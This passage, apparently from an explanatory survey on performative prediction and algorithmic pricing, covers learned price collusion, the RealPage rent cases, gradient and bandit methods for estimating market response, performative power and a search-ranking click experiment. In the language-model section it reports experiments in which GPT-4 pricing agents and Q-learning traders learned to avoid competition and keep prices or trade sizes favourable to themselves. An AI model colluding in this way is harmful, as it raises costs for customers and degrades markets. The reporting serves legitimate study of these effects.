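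In the 2020 version, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, which offer the clearest comparison, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the software had only helped managers understand their customers, isolated stations should have gained as well.

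The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which fits the idea that the algorithms took time to learn. The timing doesn't show what they learned. Misclassified stations could distort the estimates, and a brand that buys new software may change other parts of its pricing strategy at the same time.

Fast reactions might also raise prices without learned punishment. In a model by Brown and MacKay, which Hansen and colleagues discuss, prices can differ from the Nash equilibrium when firms know demand perfectly but can update their prices at different times. If one publisher can change its price hourly and the other only weekly, the slower one is effectively the leader from the earlier example and charges 35.71, while the faster one charges 33.93. But under this mechanism, prices should rise slightly when only one of two sellers becomes faster, and Assad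 and colleagues found no increase in that case.

### Language models and trading algorithms

A language model can set prices without long training, which weakens the objection about training time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a record of past prices and sales and asked it to choose the next price. When it was the only seller, it found prices close to the most profitable one. When two copies competed for 300 rounds, both charged more than the Nash price.

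The wording of the instructions affected how far prices were above the Nash level. One version included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the Nash level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, where the model's written plans also showed more concern about starting a price war. A firm could therefore cause high prices with an instruction that looks like ordinary business advice.

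These experiments simulated customers with a demand formula, and both sellers used the same model with similarly styled instructions. Shops with different software, or with managers who overrule it, might compete harder. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what current systems would charge. The experiments are better evidence that pursuing long-run profit can lead a capable agent to avoid competition without being asked to.

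Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) find a similar result for financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulate informed traders who use Q-learning in a market based on Kyle's model. The traders learn to place smaller orders than they would under competition. In the earlier example, collusion would have raised the profit of each of two informed traders from $2,778 to $3,125. Smaller orders also put less of the traders' information into the price, so the price becomes a worse guide to the share's value.

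They find that this happens in two ways. When there is little random trading, a trader can infer from the price that another has bought too much, and the algorithms learn to respond with a period of aggressive trading. When there is a lot of random trading, traders can't reliably infer this from the price. An aggressive order sometimes loses money by bad luck, and the algorithm then lowers its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading is. It stops trading aggressively, so it never discovers that the estimate is too low. The lender that rejected all self-employed applicants had the same problem.

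The second mechanism is a shared learning error that doesn't depend on a threat of punishment, so it may disappear if one trader explores more or uses a better algorithm. Real traders also differ in their data and methods much more than simulated copies do. Dou and colleagues' results show that prices can favour the traders even without punishment, which makes it harder to define collusion by what an algorithm does.

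### Rents and RealPage

Courts have dealt mainly with competitors that are linked more directly, through their use of the same company's software. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. According to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, renters filed class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. They alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents.

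If one program advised both publishers and maximised their total profit, it would recommend 50 euros to each. This would not require either publisher to learn a punishment strategy or misestimate demand. A program that advised each publisher separately but used the other's confidential sales and prices could also make coordination easier. The RealPage cases concern this use of private data from competing landlords.

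The US Department of Justice brought its own case against RealPage in North Carolina, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment bars RealPage from using confidential information to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's separate case was still active then. The state's attorney general alleged that landlords had used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

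WSOC-TV reports that Greystar, one of the largest landlords, also settled, paying 7 million dollars to several states and agreeing not to use RealPage to set rents. Another property manager, Willow Bridge, later settled with the authorities in the North Carolina federal case, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

The renters' class actions against the companies that settled ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to the settlements (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who paid rent on at least one lease in an apartment property licensed to use the software at any time from 18 October 2018 to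 21 November 2025.

 

The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the settlements ended the claims against them without a ruling on who was right. The cases therefore don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Strupp quotes a legal expert who calls the outcome "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

The Justice Department's remedy restricts the data the software may use, which makes one route to coordination harder. In principle, landlords whose programs used only their own records could still end up charging high rents if the programs' price experiments were correlated, or if the programs learned to respond to competitors' publicly advertised rents.

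## How can an agent learn how the market responds to it?

To find its performative optimum, an agent has to know how the market would respond to decisions it has not made. The rival sellers ran price experiments to find out. An agent can also use past changes in its own decisions, or assumptions about how people behave.

Suppose a small museum charges p euros for admission, and 100 − 2p people come on an average day. One more visitor costs the museum nothing. Revenue is highest at a price of 25 euros, which brings in 50 visitors and 1,250 euros a day. The museum doesn't know this formula. It charges 20 euros, gets 60 visitors and takes 1,200 euros. (The figures are an illustration.)

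### The part of the slope that the data leave out

The slope of the museum's revenue has two parts, like the slope of the bank's risk. At a price of 20 euros, charging one euro more directly adds 60 euros a day. The effect through changed data is a loss of 40 euros a day, because two visitors stay away. The slope is therefore 20 euros a day per euro of price.

To estimate the second part, Izzo and colleagues assume that the agent knows what type of distribution its data follow, but not how the distribution's parameters depend on θ. Suppose the number of visitors follows a normal distribution with mean f(θ) and a fixed variance σ². The slope of the performative risk is then

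average slope of the loss in θ + f′(θ) × average of ℓ(z; θ)(z − f(θ))/σ²,

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on an observation z, f′(θ) is the change in the mean per unit change in θ, and both averages are over the current data. The last average measures how much the expected loss changes when the mean rises by one. For the museum it is −20, because one more visitor lowers the loss by the price of a ticket. The museum can compute both averages from last week's records. The only missing number is f′(θ), which is −2.

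### Performative gradient descent

Izzo and colleagues' algorithm, performative gradient descent, estimates the missing number from the agent's own earlier deployments.

1. The agent deploys a decision and records it together with the average of the resulting data.
2. For the first few rounds it takes ordinary gradient steps, which leave out the market's response but at least change the decision.
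3. It then compares recent rounds and divides the change in the average by the change in the decision. With several decisions at once, it uses a least-squares fit.
4. It adds the two parts of the slope, takes a step and repeats from there.

Suppose the museum changes its price by 10 cents for each euro of slope. The first, ordinary step raises the price from 20 to 26 euros, and visitors fall from 60 to 48. The museum lost 12 visitors when the price rose by 6 euros, so its estimate of f′ is −2. At 26 euros, the direct part of the slope is +48 and the other part is −52, so the museum lowers the price to 25.60 euros, then to 25.36 and 25.22.

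Real attendance varies from day to day, which makes the division in step 3 delicate. If each recorded average is wrong by at most δ and the two decisions are a distance s apart, the estimate of f′ is wrong by at most

2δ/s + Ms/2,

where M limits how fast the true slope changes. A large change in price blurs any curve in demand, and a small one magnifies the noise. If the museum's averages may be wrong by one visitor, the first change of 6 euros gives an estimate within 0.33 of the truth. The last change, of 14 cents, could give an error of about 14, seven times the slope itself. Using more past rounds averages out some of the noise, but brings in decisions further from the current one.

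Izzo and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a point where the slope of the performative risk is nearly zero. The proof assumes a single decision, normally distributed data with fixed variance, and a convex performative risk. It also requires the algorithm to stop once its estimated slope is small. After a certain number of rounds, which depends on the error in the averages, further steps bring no improvement.

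In another simulation, a distributor set prices between 0 and 5 for five goods. Average demand for each good was about 6.5 at a price of zero and fell by 1.5 for each unit increase in price. The distributor observed 500 customers at each set of prices. After 14 ordinary steps, the algorithm reversed direction and converged to the best prices, about 2.2 each. Ordinary gradient descent went to the stable prices, about 4.4 each. By the demand formula, the average customer spends about 36 at the best prices and nothing at the stable ones.

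This confirms that the algorithm works when demand has the form it assumes. The demand formula fails at high prices, giving an average demand of about −0.9 at the price cap of 5. Izzo and colleagues report that prices stay at 5 under full retraining. With the constants they list, though, negative demand would make a retrained distributor cut every price to zero, and in the next round it would raise them all back to 5.

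### Trials around the current decision

An agent that learns only from its past changes can't learn about a decision it has never changed. For example, the museum might choose between posters that cost the same to print. The poster doesn't affect what each visitor pays, so its direct effect on revenue is zero and ordinary gradient steps don't change it. It affects revenue only through attendance, but the museum has no data on that effect because it has never changed the poster.

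Hamaguchi and colleagues built a test problem in which one decision does not appear in the loss formula, and performative gradient descent stayed near its starting point. In their own method, from July 2026, the agent tests each of its d decisions separately. It deploys a slightly higher value and a slightly lower one, holding the other decisions fixed, and divides the difference in the market's response by the difference between the two values. Including one deployment of the current decisions, each step takes 2d + 1 deployments, or 21 price lists for a shop with ten goods.

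The agent must again know its loss and the type of distribution, but the distribution no longer has to be normal. Sales might follow a Poisson distribution, for example, which is a standard model for counts. The averages must respond smoothly to the decision, which rules out a price at which many customers leave at once. Decisions must stay within a bounded range, and estimation error must shrink at the usual rate as samples accumulate. Under these conditions the method finds a point where the slope is as close to zero as the agent likes. By the theorem, halving the permitted slope can require 32 times as many observations.

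Their pricing test has ten goods, with prices between 0 and 5. Average sales of each good are between 12 and 13 at a price of zero and fall by 2 per unit of price, so the best prices are a little above 3. Every price starts at 5, where the formula gives total revenue of about 125, compared with about 195 at the best prices. Both the full method and a less demanding version, which updates its estimate for one good at a time, quickly approached the best prices. Over ten trials, the less demanding version ended significantly closer to the optimum than ordinary retraining did. Its advantage over black-box search, which uses only profit, could be due to chance (p = 0.375).

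Starting with prices at the cap is another reason to use deliberate trials. Ordinary gradient steps can only push the prices upwards, so they never move, and a method that relies on past price changes has no data to use.

### Does a zero slope mean the optimum?

Gradient methods stop where the slope is zero. If the performative risk is convex, that point is the optimum; otherwise, it may be only a local one. A convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk, because the data also change with the agent's actions.

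Miller and colleagues prove that one further condition, mixture dominance, can settle the matter. Hold the decision under judgement fixed and vary only the one that produced the data. Mixture dominance requires the expected loss on data from a halfway decision to be no higher than the average of the expected losses at the two ends, and likewise for other proportions. If it holds, the curvature of the performative risk is at least

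γ − 2εβ,

so the risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β).

The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prints this expression as β − 2εγ, which appears to swap the two constants. An example shows which version is right. Let the loss be −2θz + θ²/2, and let deploying θ produce z = 0.6θ. Then γ is 1, β is 2 and ε is 0.6. The performative risk is −0.7θ², whose curvature is −1.4, and this equals 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 2. The survey's version gives +0.8 and would wrongly promise that a downhill search finds the optimum. (In the bus operator's case β and γ were both 1, so the two versions agree.)

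The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the museum, γ is 0, β is 1 and ε is 2, so the guaranteed curvature is −4, but the actual curvature of minus revenue is +4. The bound is lower because it also has to cover markets where higher prices attract visitors, whereas in this one they drive visitors away. Miller and colleagues have a stronger result for location-scale families, in which the decision shifts or stretches a fixed random distribution linearly. For these families, the performative risk can be convex however strong the agent's influence is. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that other families also satisfy mixture dominance.

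### Searching on profit alone

An agent can also ignore the two parts of the slope and look only at its loss. In the version of black-box search that Miller and colleagues tested, the agent changes its decision by a small random amount and multiplies the resulting loss by the direction of the change.

Suppose that in each trial the museum randomly sets its price one euro above or below 20. Revenue is 1,218 euros at a price of 21 and 1,178 at 19. If the first counts as positive and the second as negative, their average is 20, exactly the slope of revenue at a price of 20. But each trial gives a number about sixty times too large, with a random sign, so the museum would need a great many trials before the average was useful.

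Because the agent assumes so little, it needs many samples. If the performative risk is convex, the number needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk grows roughly as d²/Δ², so cutting Δ to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many samples.

### Reusing the whole distribution

A bank that deploys a credit model sees which applicants repaid as well as its total loss, so it can work out how any other model would have scored on the same people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a bandit method by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that uses this information. A bandit method balances trying new options against using the best one found so far.

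For an untried model θ, the bank calculates Risk(θ, D(φ)) on the data from its current model φ. The true performative risk of θ can differ from this only because deploying θ would change the data, and the difference is at most L_zε‖θ − φ‖. In the coin example with μ and ε both 0.2, L_z is 1. If the bank has deployed φ = 0.25, its performative risk is 0.1875. On the same data, θ = 0 has a risk of 0.25. The change in the data could lower this by at most 0.05, to 0.20, which is still higher than 0.1875. By the same calculation, this single deployment rules out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45.

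The bank needs a correct upper limit on ε for this. If it believed that ε was 0.05, it would rule out everything outside the range from 0.20 to 0.30, including the true optimum of 0.333. An agent that underestimates its influence can therefore rule out the best decision without trying it.

The method does not require convexity, since it searches the whole range. Its guarantee concerns regret, here the total excess of performative risk over the optimum across T deployments. Apart from logarithmic factors, this grows no faster than

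√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

The first term comes from sampling error and is all that remains when ε is zero. The second comes from the market's response and is punishing when there are many decisions. With d = 10, halving the average regret per deployment could take 4,096 times as many deployments. (The d in the formula is a measure of the problem's difficulty that may be smaller than the number of decisions.)

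### Fitting a model of the response

A plug-in method estimates D(θ) and then picks the decision that would be best if the estimate were correct. Miller and colleagues do this in two stages for data that shift linearly with θ. The agent first deploys random values of θ and uses linear regression to estimate how the data shift. It then deploys θ = 0 repeatedly to collect data free of its influence. It can simulate any other decision, without deploying it, by adding the estimated shift to these data.

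If the model of the response is correct, the number of samples needed grows only as d/Δ, provided each observation has about as many components as there are decisions. Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method on the simulated lender. When the lender's influence was weak, the method converged within a few thousand samples, while black-box search had not fully converged after a million. The simulated borrowers respond in exactly the linear way the method assumes, so the gap would probably be smaller with real borrowers.

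The fitted form may also be wrong. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) bounds the resulting excess risk by the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but the misspecification error, which comes from choosing the wrong form, remains. The seller who fitted a straight line to exponential demand at prices of 1 and 5 makes a misspecification error and permanently loses about 6 per cent of revenue.

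A 6 per cent loss may still be worth accepting when data are scarce. Lin and Zrnic conclude that a wrong model can then do better than a bandit method, because the bandit's error shrinks slowly. But it is hard to know how wrong the model is. They measure misspecification by the largest distance between the true and modelled distributions across all decisions, including those the agent has never tried. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds the distance between the chosen decision and the true optimum if either the true or the fitted risk is strongly convex, though an agent can check this only for the fitted risk.

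A plug-in model can also come from economic theory. A common one assumes that applicants know the lender's rule and change their figures whenever approval is worth more to them than the effort. Suppose approval is worth the effort of raising a credit score by up to 50 points, and the cutoff is 600. Everybody between 550 and 600 then moves to exactly 600, and nobody else moves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021), who object that real responses are rarely so abrupt. The error can hurt applicants, because a lender who believes the model will raise its cutoff to 650. An honest applicant with a score of 620 then has to raise it by 30 points, even if other applicants don't respond as the model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose adding noise to the assumed responses, which leads to less severe rules.

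| Method | What the agent must know | What it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative gradient descent | Its loss and the type of distribution | A point of near-zero slope | One deployment per step, but useless without past changes |
| Finite differences | The same | The same, under weaker conditions | 2d + 1 deployments per step |
| Black-box search | Only the loss it incurs | The optimum, if the performative risk is convex | Very many noisy trials |
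| Bandit with full data | Its loss, and limits on ε and L_z | The optimum, without convexity | Deployments grow steeply with d |
| Plug-in model | The form of the response | The best decision under that form | A varied set of trials, and a permanent error if the form is wrong |

For a firm with two or three prices and steady demand, paired trials around the current prices are probably the safest choice. A firm with hundreds of prices can hardly avoid assuming some form for the market's response.

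### When an agent's own records cannot show its effect

A firm with years of records may hope to skip the trials. Whether it can depends on how it made its past decisions.

Suppose the museum charges 20 euros on ordinary days and 28 on public holidays, when 120 − 2p people would come at a price of p euros. It records 60 visitors on ordinary days and 64 on holidays. On a line fitted to these figures, each extra euro adds half a visitor. Adding the type of day to the model doesn't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the holiday, because the price never varied within either type of day.

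The bank in the coin example has the same problem. With a model of 0.25 in place, 75 per cent of applicants with good records repay. The bank would see this rate if μ = 0.25 and it had no influence, if μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, or if μ = 0.175 and ε = 0.3. The best models in the three cases are 0.25, 0.333 and 0.438, but the bank can't tell which case it is in, however many more applicants it observes under this model.

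Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when such records are enough. They assume, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, that a prediction affects only the outcome and not the applicant's features. The outcome Y is then a function of the features X, the prediction Ŷ and random noise, and the agent can try to learn this function by treating its past prediction as one more input. This requires firms to have recorded their predictions. Even then, the guarantees fail if the prediction is a continuous function of the features with no random element, as most credit scores are.

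Randomisation removes the problem. Suppose the bank takes applicants with good records and randomly gives some a forecast of 75 per cent and the others a forecast of 65 per cent. If 75 per cent of the first group repay and 73 per cent of the second, raising the forecast by ten points has raised repayment by two, so ε is 0.2. A precise estimate takes time, because even with 3,750 borrowers in each group the standard error of the difference in repayment rates is about one percentage point.

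Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify two other cases in which the records can be enough. One is a model whose predictions take only a few distinct values. For example, a bank that rounds its forecasts to the nearest ten per cent gives forecasts of 60 and 70 per cent to applicants it scores at 64 and 66 per cent, even though they are otherwise nearly alike. The other is a prediction rule that is complicated enough relative to the true relationship that the two can be told apart.

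An agent may not need to learn the market's whole response function. Kim and Perdomo (2023) show that a fairly simple model, trained on data from randomised predictions, can be enough to pick the best predictor from a simple class for a range of losses.

Randomising costs the museum little if its price is already near the best one. Charging 24 or 26 euros brings in 1,248 euros a day, 2 euros less than charging 25. A wider test at 20 and 30 euros loses 50 euros a day but estimates the slope more precisely over the same number of days. If attendance typically varies by 10 visitors a day, estimating the slope to within a typical error of 1 takes 100 days of the narrow test or 4 days of the wide one, and either test loses 200 euros in total.

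### Sellers who stop learning

Now suppose the museum never experiments. Each day it fits a line to all its records and charges the price that would be best if the line were correct.

The museum starts by charging 21 euros one day and 24 euros another. Both days happen to be quiet, with 52 and 48 visitors, when the averages at those prices are 58 and 52. The line through these two points is 80 − (4/3)p, where p is the price. Predicted revenue is highest at 30 euros, with 40 visitors. Attendance at 30 euros does average 40, so the museum has no reason to change its price, and it takes 1,200 euros a day instead of the 1,250 it could earn at the best price.

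More days at 30 euros make the museum more certain that 40 people come at that price. They add almost no information about how attendance changes with price, and the museum's estimate of that slope still depends on two quiet days at the start. Random variation in attendance will change the price slightly, but by less as the records grow.

Researchers call this incomplete learning. Den Boer and Zwart have studied it in pricing, as have Keskin and Zeevi. A seller that always charges its estimated best price may stop learning before it has found the true one. The museum could have been trapped at other prices too. If it had estimated its daily visitors as 40 − 0.5p, it would have stayed at 40 euros, with 20 visitors and 800 euros a day, and every forecast would still have come true.

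The museum stopped learning because its prices stopped varying, even though it serves everyone and is willing to revise both numbers in its model. The lender who turned away all self-employed applicants also stopped learning, but because it lacked data on a whole group. A seller in the museum's position has to keep varying its prices on purpose. It can require each new price to differ from the average of past prices by some minimum amount, and let that minimum shrink slowly enough that it can still learn the slope. Besbes and Zeevi's seller did something similar by always testing two nearby prices.

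### Markets that respond slowly

Even a well-designed trial can mislead if it ends too soon. Suppose the museum gets 100 − 2p visitors in the long run, but each month attendance closes only half of the remaining gap to that level, because regulars take time to find other things to do. If the museum raises its price from 20 to 24 euros for a month, attendance falls from 60 to 56 in that month, whereas it would eventually fall to 52 if the higher price stayed in place.

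The museum concludes that each euro added to the price loses one visitor a day. Its fitted line is 80 − p, so the best price appears to be 40 euros, which would bring 40 visitors and 1,600 euros a day. When it charges 40 euros, daily revenue in the first month is 1,520 euros, close enough to the forecast to look like a success. Revenue then falls to 1,160, 980 and 890 euros a day in the following months, and continues towards 800. At a price of 25 euros, it would have settled at 1,250.

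| Length of the test at 24 euros | Share of the response it captures | Best price it suggests | Long-run daily revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 40.00 | 800 |
| 2 months | 75% | 30.00 | 1,200 |
| 3 months | 87.5% | 27.14 | 1,241 |
| 4 months | 93.75% | 26.00 | 1,248 |

A short test can also exaggerate the response if visitors put off their trips when the price goes up and come back later. If the test showed one and a half times the long-run change, the price calculated from it would be 20 euros, which is too low.

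The distribution map D(θ) can't represent any of this, because it depends only on the current decision. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj let the data depend on the previous distribution as well. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this version, the agent seeks the best result under the distribution that emerges once its model has stayed in place. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj prove that retraining still converges to a stable point if the combined dependence is weak enough. Even if the museum could measure the long run perfectly, a stable point would be the wrong target.

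Ray and colleagues (2022) look for the optimum instead. They assume that the effect of earlier decisions fades geometrically, by the same proportion each period, as it does at the museum. They give methods for agents that can observe the slope of their loss and for agents that can observe only the loss, and they apply these methods to parking prices.

Under this assumption, the simplest remedy is to wait. The museum can hold each price for five months and then measure attendance, once 97 per cent of the response has arrived. It can also save time by extrapolating. In the first three months at 24 euros, attendance falls by 4, then 2, then 1. If each fall is half the one before, the total will be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 8 visitors, which is the correct long-run figure. The extrapolation relies on the rate being constant, and daily noise makes that rate hard to estimate.

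Waiting for the full response can take years when the market responds slowly or the agent has many decisions to make. If attendance closed a tenth of the remaining gap each month, 97 per cent of the response would take 33 months. At that pace, a shop with ten goods that tried its 21 price lists one after another would need almost 58 years for a single step of the finite-difference method.

A long test also leaves more time for other things to change attendance, such as a recession or a new exhibition across town. If the museum has a second branch, it can keep the old price there and compare attendance at the two, as long as the branches attract similar visitors and the higher price doesn't send people from one to the other.

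## How much do real systems move the markets they predict?

The museum measured how visitors respond to its prices so that it could choose a better one. A competition authority may ask the same question about a firm it doesn't run, because a firm that can easily change what people do has power over them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of it. Performative power, P, is the largest average change in participants' data that a firm can cause with a given set of actions:

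P = the largest value, over all permitted actions f, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Suppose a booking site lists two hotels in a small town, with the Anchor above the Bell, and an authority wants to know how far the site can influence who stays at the Anchor. The participants u are the 1,000 people who look for a room each month. The permitted actions f are the changes to the page that the authority wants to examine, such as swapping the two hotels. The data z(u) record what guest u does now, 1 for booking the Anchor and 0 for anything else, and z_f(u) is what the same guest would do after the change. At least one of the two is always counterfactual, because nobody sees both versions of the page at once. The distance, dist, is the difference between the two numbers, ignoring its sign, and E averages over chance. If the swap would change 200 guests' decisions,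 P is at least 0.2. (The figures are an illustration.)

A firm's performative power therefore depends on which user behaviour is measured. The booking site might have a great deal of power over guests' choice of hotel and almost none over whether they travel.

### A limit on the gain from steering

A firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. To show this, Hardt and colleagues let the permitted actions be all the models the firm could deploy, and the data be everything that enters its loss. As before, L_z is the maximum rate at which the loss changes as the data change. They then consider a firm that fits a model to data from any past deployment and ignores the response.

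1. Every deployment produces data within an average distance P of today's data, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart.
2. Moving from the old data to the data that the fitted model produces can therefore raise its risk by at most 2L_zP.
3. On the old data, the fitted model does at least as well as the performative optimum, because the firm chose it to have the lowest risk there.
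4. The optimum's risk on the old data is at most 2L_zP above its risk on its own data.

Together, these steps imply that the fitted model's performative risk is at most 4L_zP above the lowest possible. If the data come from the model still in use, they are within P of the data from any other deployment, and the bound falls to 2L_zP.

In the coin example, a bank that has deployed θ = 0.25 and can choose any θ from 0 to 0.5 can change an applicant's chance of repayment by at most 5 percentage points. If a better forecast never causes anyone to default, P is 0.05, and with L_z = 1 the bank can gain at most 0.1 from steering, though it would gain only 0.004. A small P rules out a large gain, but a large P doesn't guarantee one, because the firm may be able to change people's behaviour only in ways that don't improve its objective.

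### Why one experiment gives only a lower bound

P is a maximum over actions, so the effect of any one action is only a lower bound on P. The booking site, for example, might change more decisions by hiding the Anchor altogether. Likewise, the South African interest-rate experiment measured only the effects of the terms the lender tried.

An experiment can also miss changes that cancel each other out. Suppose the swap leads 150 guests to give up the Anchor and 50 others to choose it, perhaps because those 50 distrust whatever a site puts first. Bookings at the Anchor fall by 100, although the swap changed 200 guests' decisions. A researcher who shows the two versions to different guests can measure the fall in bookings but not the number of changed decisions.

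Even the lower bound requires that participants don't affect one another. If the site swaps the hotels for ten guests, all ten can move to the Bell, but if it swaps them for everyone, the Bell fills up and some guests go back to the Anchor. A small trial would therefore overstate how much the site can shift bookings across the whole town.

### Monopoly, outside options and competition

Hardt and colleagues work out what determines P in a model where people know a firm's rule and change their data whenever a favourable decision is worth the cost. For example, a video site might recommend some channels and not others. If a recommendation is worth 100 euros to a creator and the best alternative is worth nothing, the creator will spend up to 100 euros changing the videos to suit the site. If another outlet would bring in 60 euros, the creator will spend at most 40.

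P, measured by what the changes cost creators, is then at most 80 euros, twice the surplus over the outside option. The limit is twice the surplus because a creator may already have spent 40 euros adapting to the current rule, and a new rule could require another 40 euros of changes in the opposite direction. If the outside option is as good as the site, P is zero even when the site is the only one of its kind.

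A site that applies one rule to every creator normally falls short of this limit. If it recommends only videos longer than ten minutes, it doesn't change the behaviour of creators who already make long videos or of those who find longer videos not worth making. A site that can set a separate rule for each creator can push each one as far as they are willing to go, so in this model full personalisation gives a monopoly the most power it can have.

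With two competing firms, P can fall to zero. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans to everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and 600 is the lowest cutoff at which a lender doesn't lose money. If both required 650, either could attract all the applicants by requiring slightly less, so in equilibrium both require 600. A lender that then raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other, and they would have no reason to change their scores. Lowering the cutoff would change behaviour, but Hardt and colleagues don't permit actions that lose money, as this one would.

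This result rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that applicants treat the loans as perfect substitutes and always choose the lender with the easier cutoff. It also assumes that each applicant has only one feature, that the chance of repayment rises with it, and that changing the score doesn't change whether someone repays. Finally, it assumes that the lenders have reached a symmetric Nash equilibrium, whereas the pricing algorithms in the Q-learning experiments learned to avoid the competitive outcome. The calculation also leaves out the power that a lender would have if it had enough capital to accept losses for a year.

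Competition also affects which kind of solution firms reach. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms with the same loss function, each serving an equal, randomly chosen share of people. As the number of firms grows, each firm's influence approaches zero, and a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the market a single firm would face. If the firms colluded, they would choose that market's performative optimum instead.

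### What happens when a search result moves down

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's price-comparison service. Google had moved rivals down its search results and displayed its own service in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how many clicks such changes can redirect.

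The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the results page on the user's computer before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered ones. Some swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The extension took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice, and kept the same arrangement if someone repeated a search. It recorded the position of each click but not what people searched for.

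Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when having just joined might have changed their behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, a 44 per cent loss of traffic. The browser extension used in the experiment couldn't add boxes or advertisements, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding them by hiding those that Google had placed.

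| Change to the page | Searches | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Down one place | All on Google | 44% |
| Down two places | All on Google | 63% |
| Shopping box added | With a shopping box | 23% |
| Box and advertisements added | With a shopping box | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | With a shopping box | 53% |
| Down one place, box and advertisements added | With a shopping box | 66% |

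In every arrangement, the top result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. If an engine ranked results only by clicks, the click counts would match most of the orderings it chose, including poor ones. Relevance still affected clicks. Google's first choice received more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

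The randomisation makes this strong evidence that position causes clicks. It is weaker evidence about the exact size of the effect for the public, since the researchers recruited the participants personally, but they note that the Commission's decision reports a similar effect in Britain for a shift of two places. The last four rows of the table use far fewer data, because searches with a shopping box made up 3.2 per cent of the total, or roughly 1,500 clicks across all the arrangements.

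The experiment measures only the immediate response. Participants saw a mixture of altered and normal pages, so they had little reason to lose trust in Google. If Google made its results worse for everyone and kept them that way, some people might switch to another search engine, which would reduce Google's influence.

### From clicks to a competitor's traffic

A price-comparison site gets some visitors who don't come through Google, so losing two thirds of its clicks from Google does not mean losing two thirds of its business. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch a calculation of how much of a competitor's traffic Google could redirect, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat it in their survey.

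| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | 80% | Assumed, close to a figure in the Commission's decision |
| Share of those that arrive while the site is among the top two results | 70% | Assumed |
| Clicks lost from first position | 66% | Measured on searches with a shopping box |
| Effect in second position, relative to first | 80% | Assumed |

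The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.66 × 0.8, is about 30 per cent. This estimate is conservative because it applies the weaker second-place effect to all referrals from the top two positions.

According to the Commission, up to 82 per cent of traffic to comparison services in the European Economic Area came through Google. The survey dates this figure to 2012 and the report on the experiment dates it to 2022, but 2022 can't be right because the Commission's decision is from 2017.

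The assumption about second position looks safe. When the extension moved the second result down one place, it lost 39 per cent of its clicks, only about a tenth less than the 44 per cent for the first. The 30 per cent estimate depends more on the other inputs. It would fall to about 20 per cent if Google only moved the site down one place, without adding boxes or advertisements, or to 11 per cent if the site got 30 per cent of its referrals from Google instead of 80. The estimate therefore illustrates how to connect a click experiment to a competition case, and an authority would need the site's own traffic records to replace the assumptions.

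### Published estimates of home values

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates, called Zestimates, of the market value of about 104 million homes. Owners see the estimate before they set an asking price, and buyers see it next to that price. Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the same home and similar ones nearby, which creates a feedback loop.

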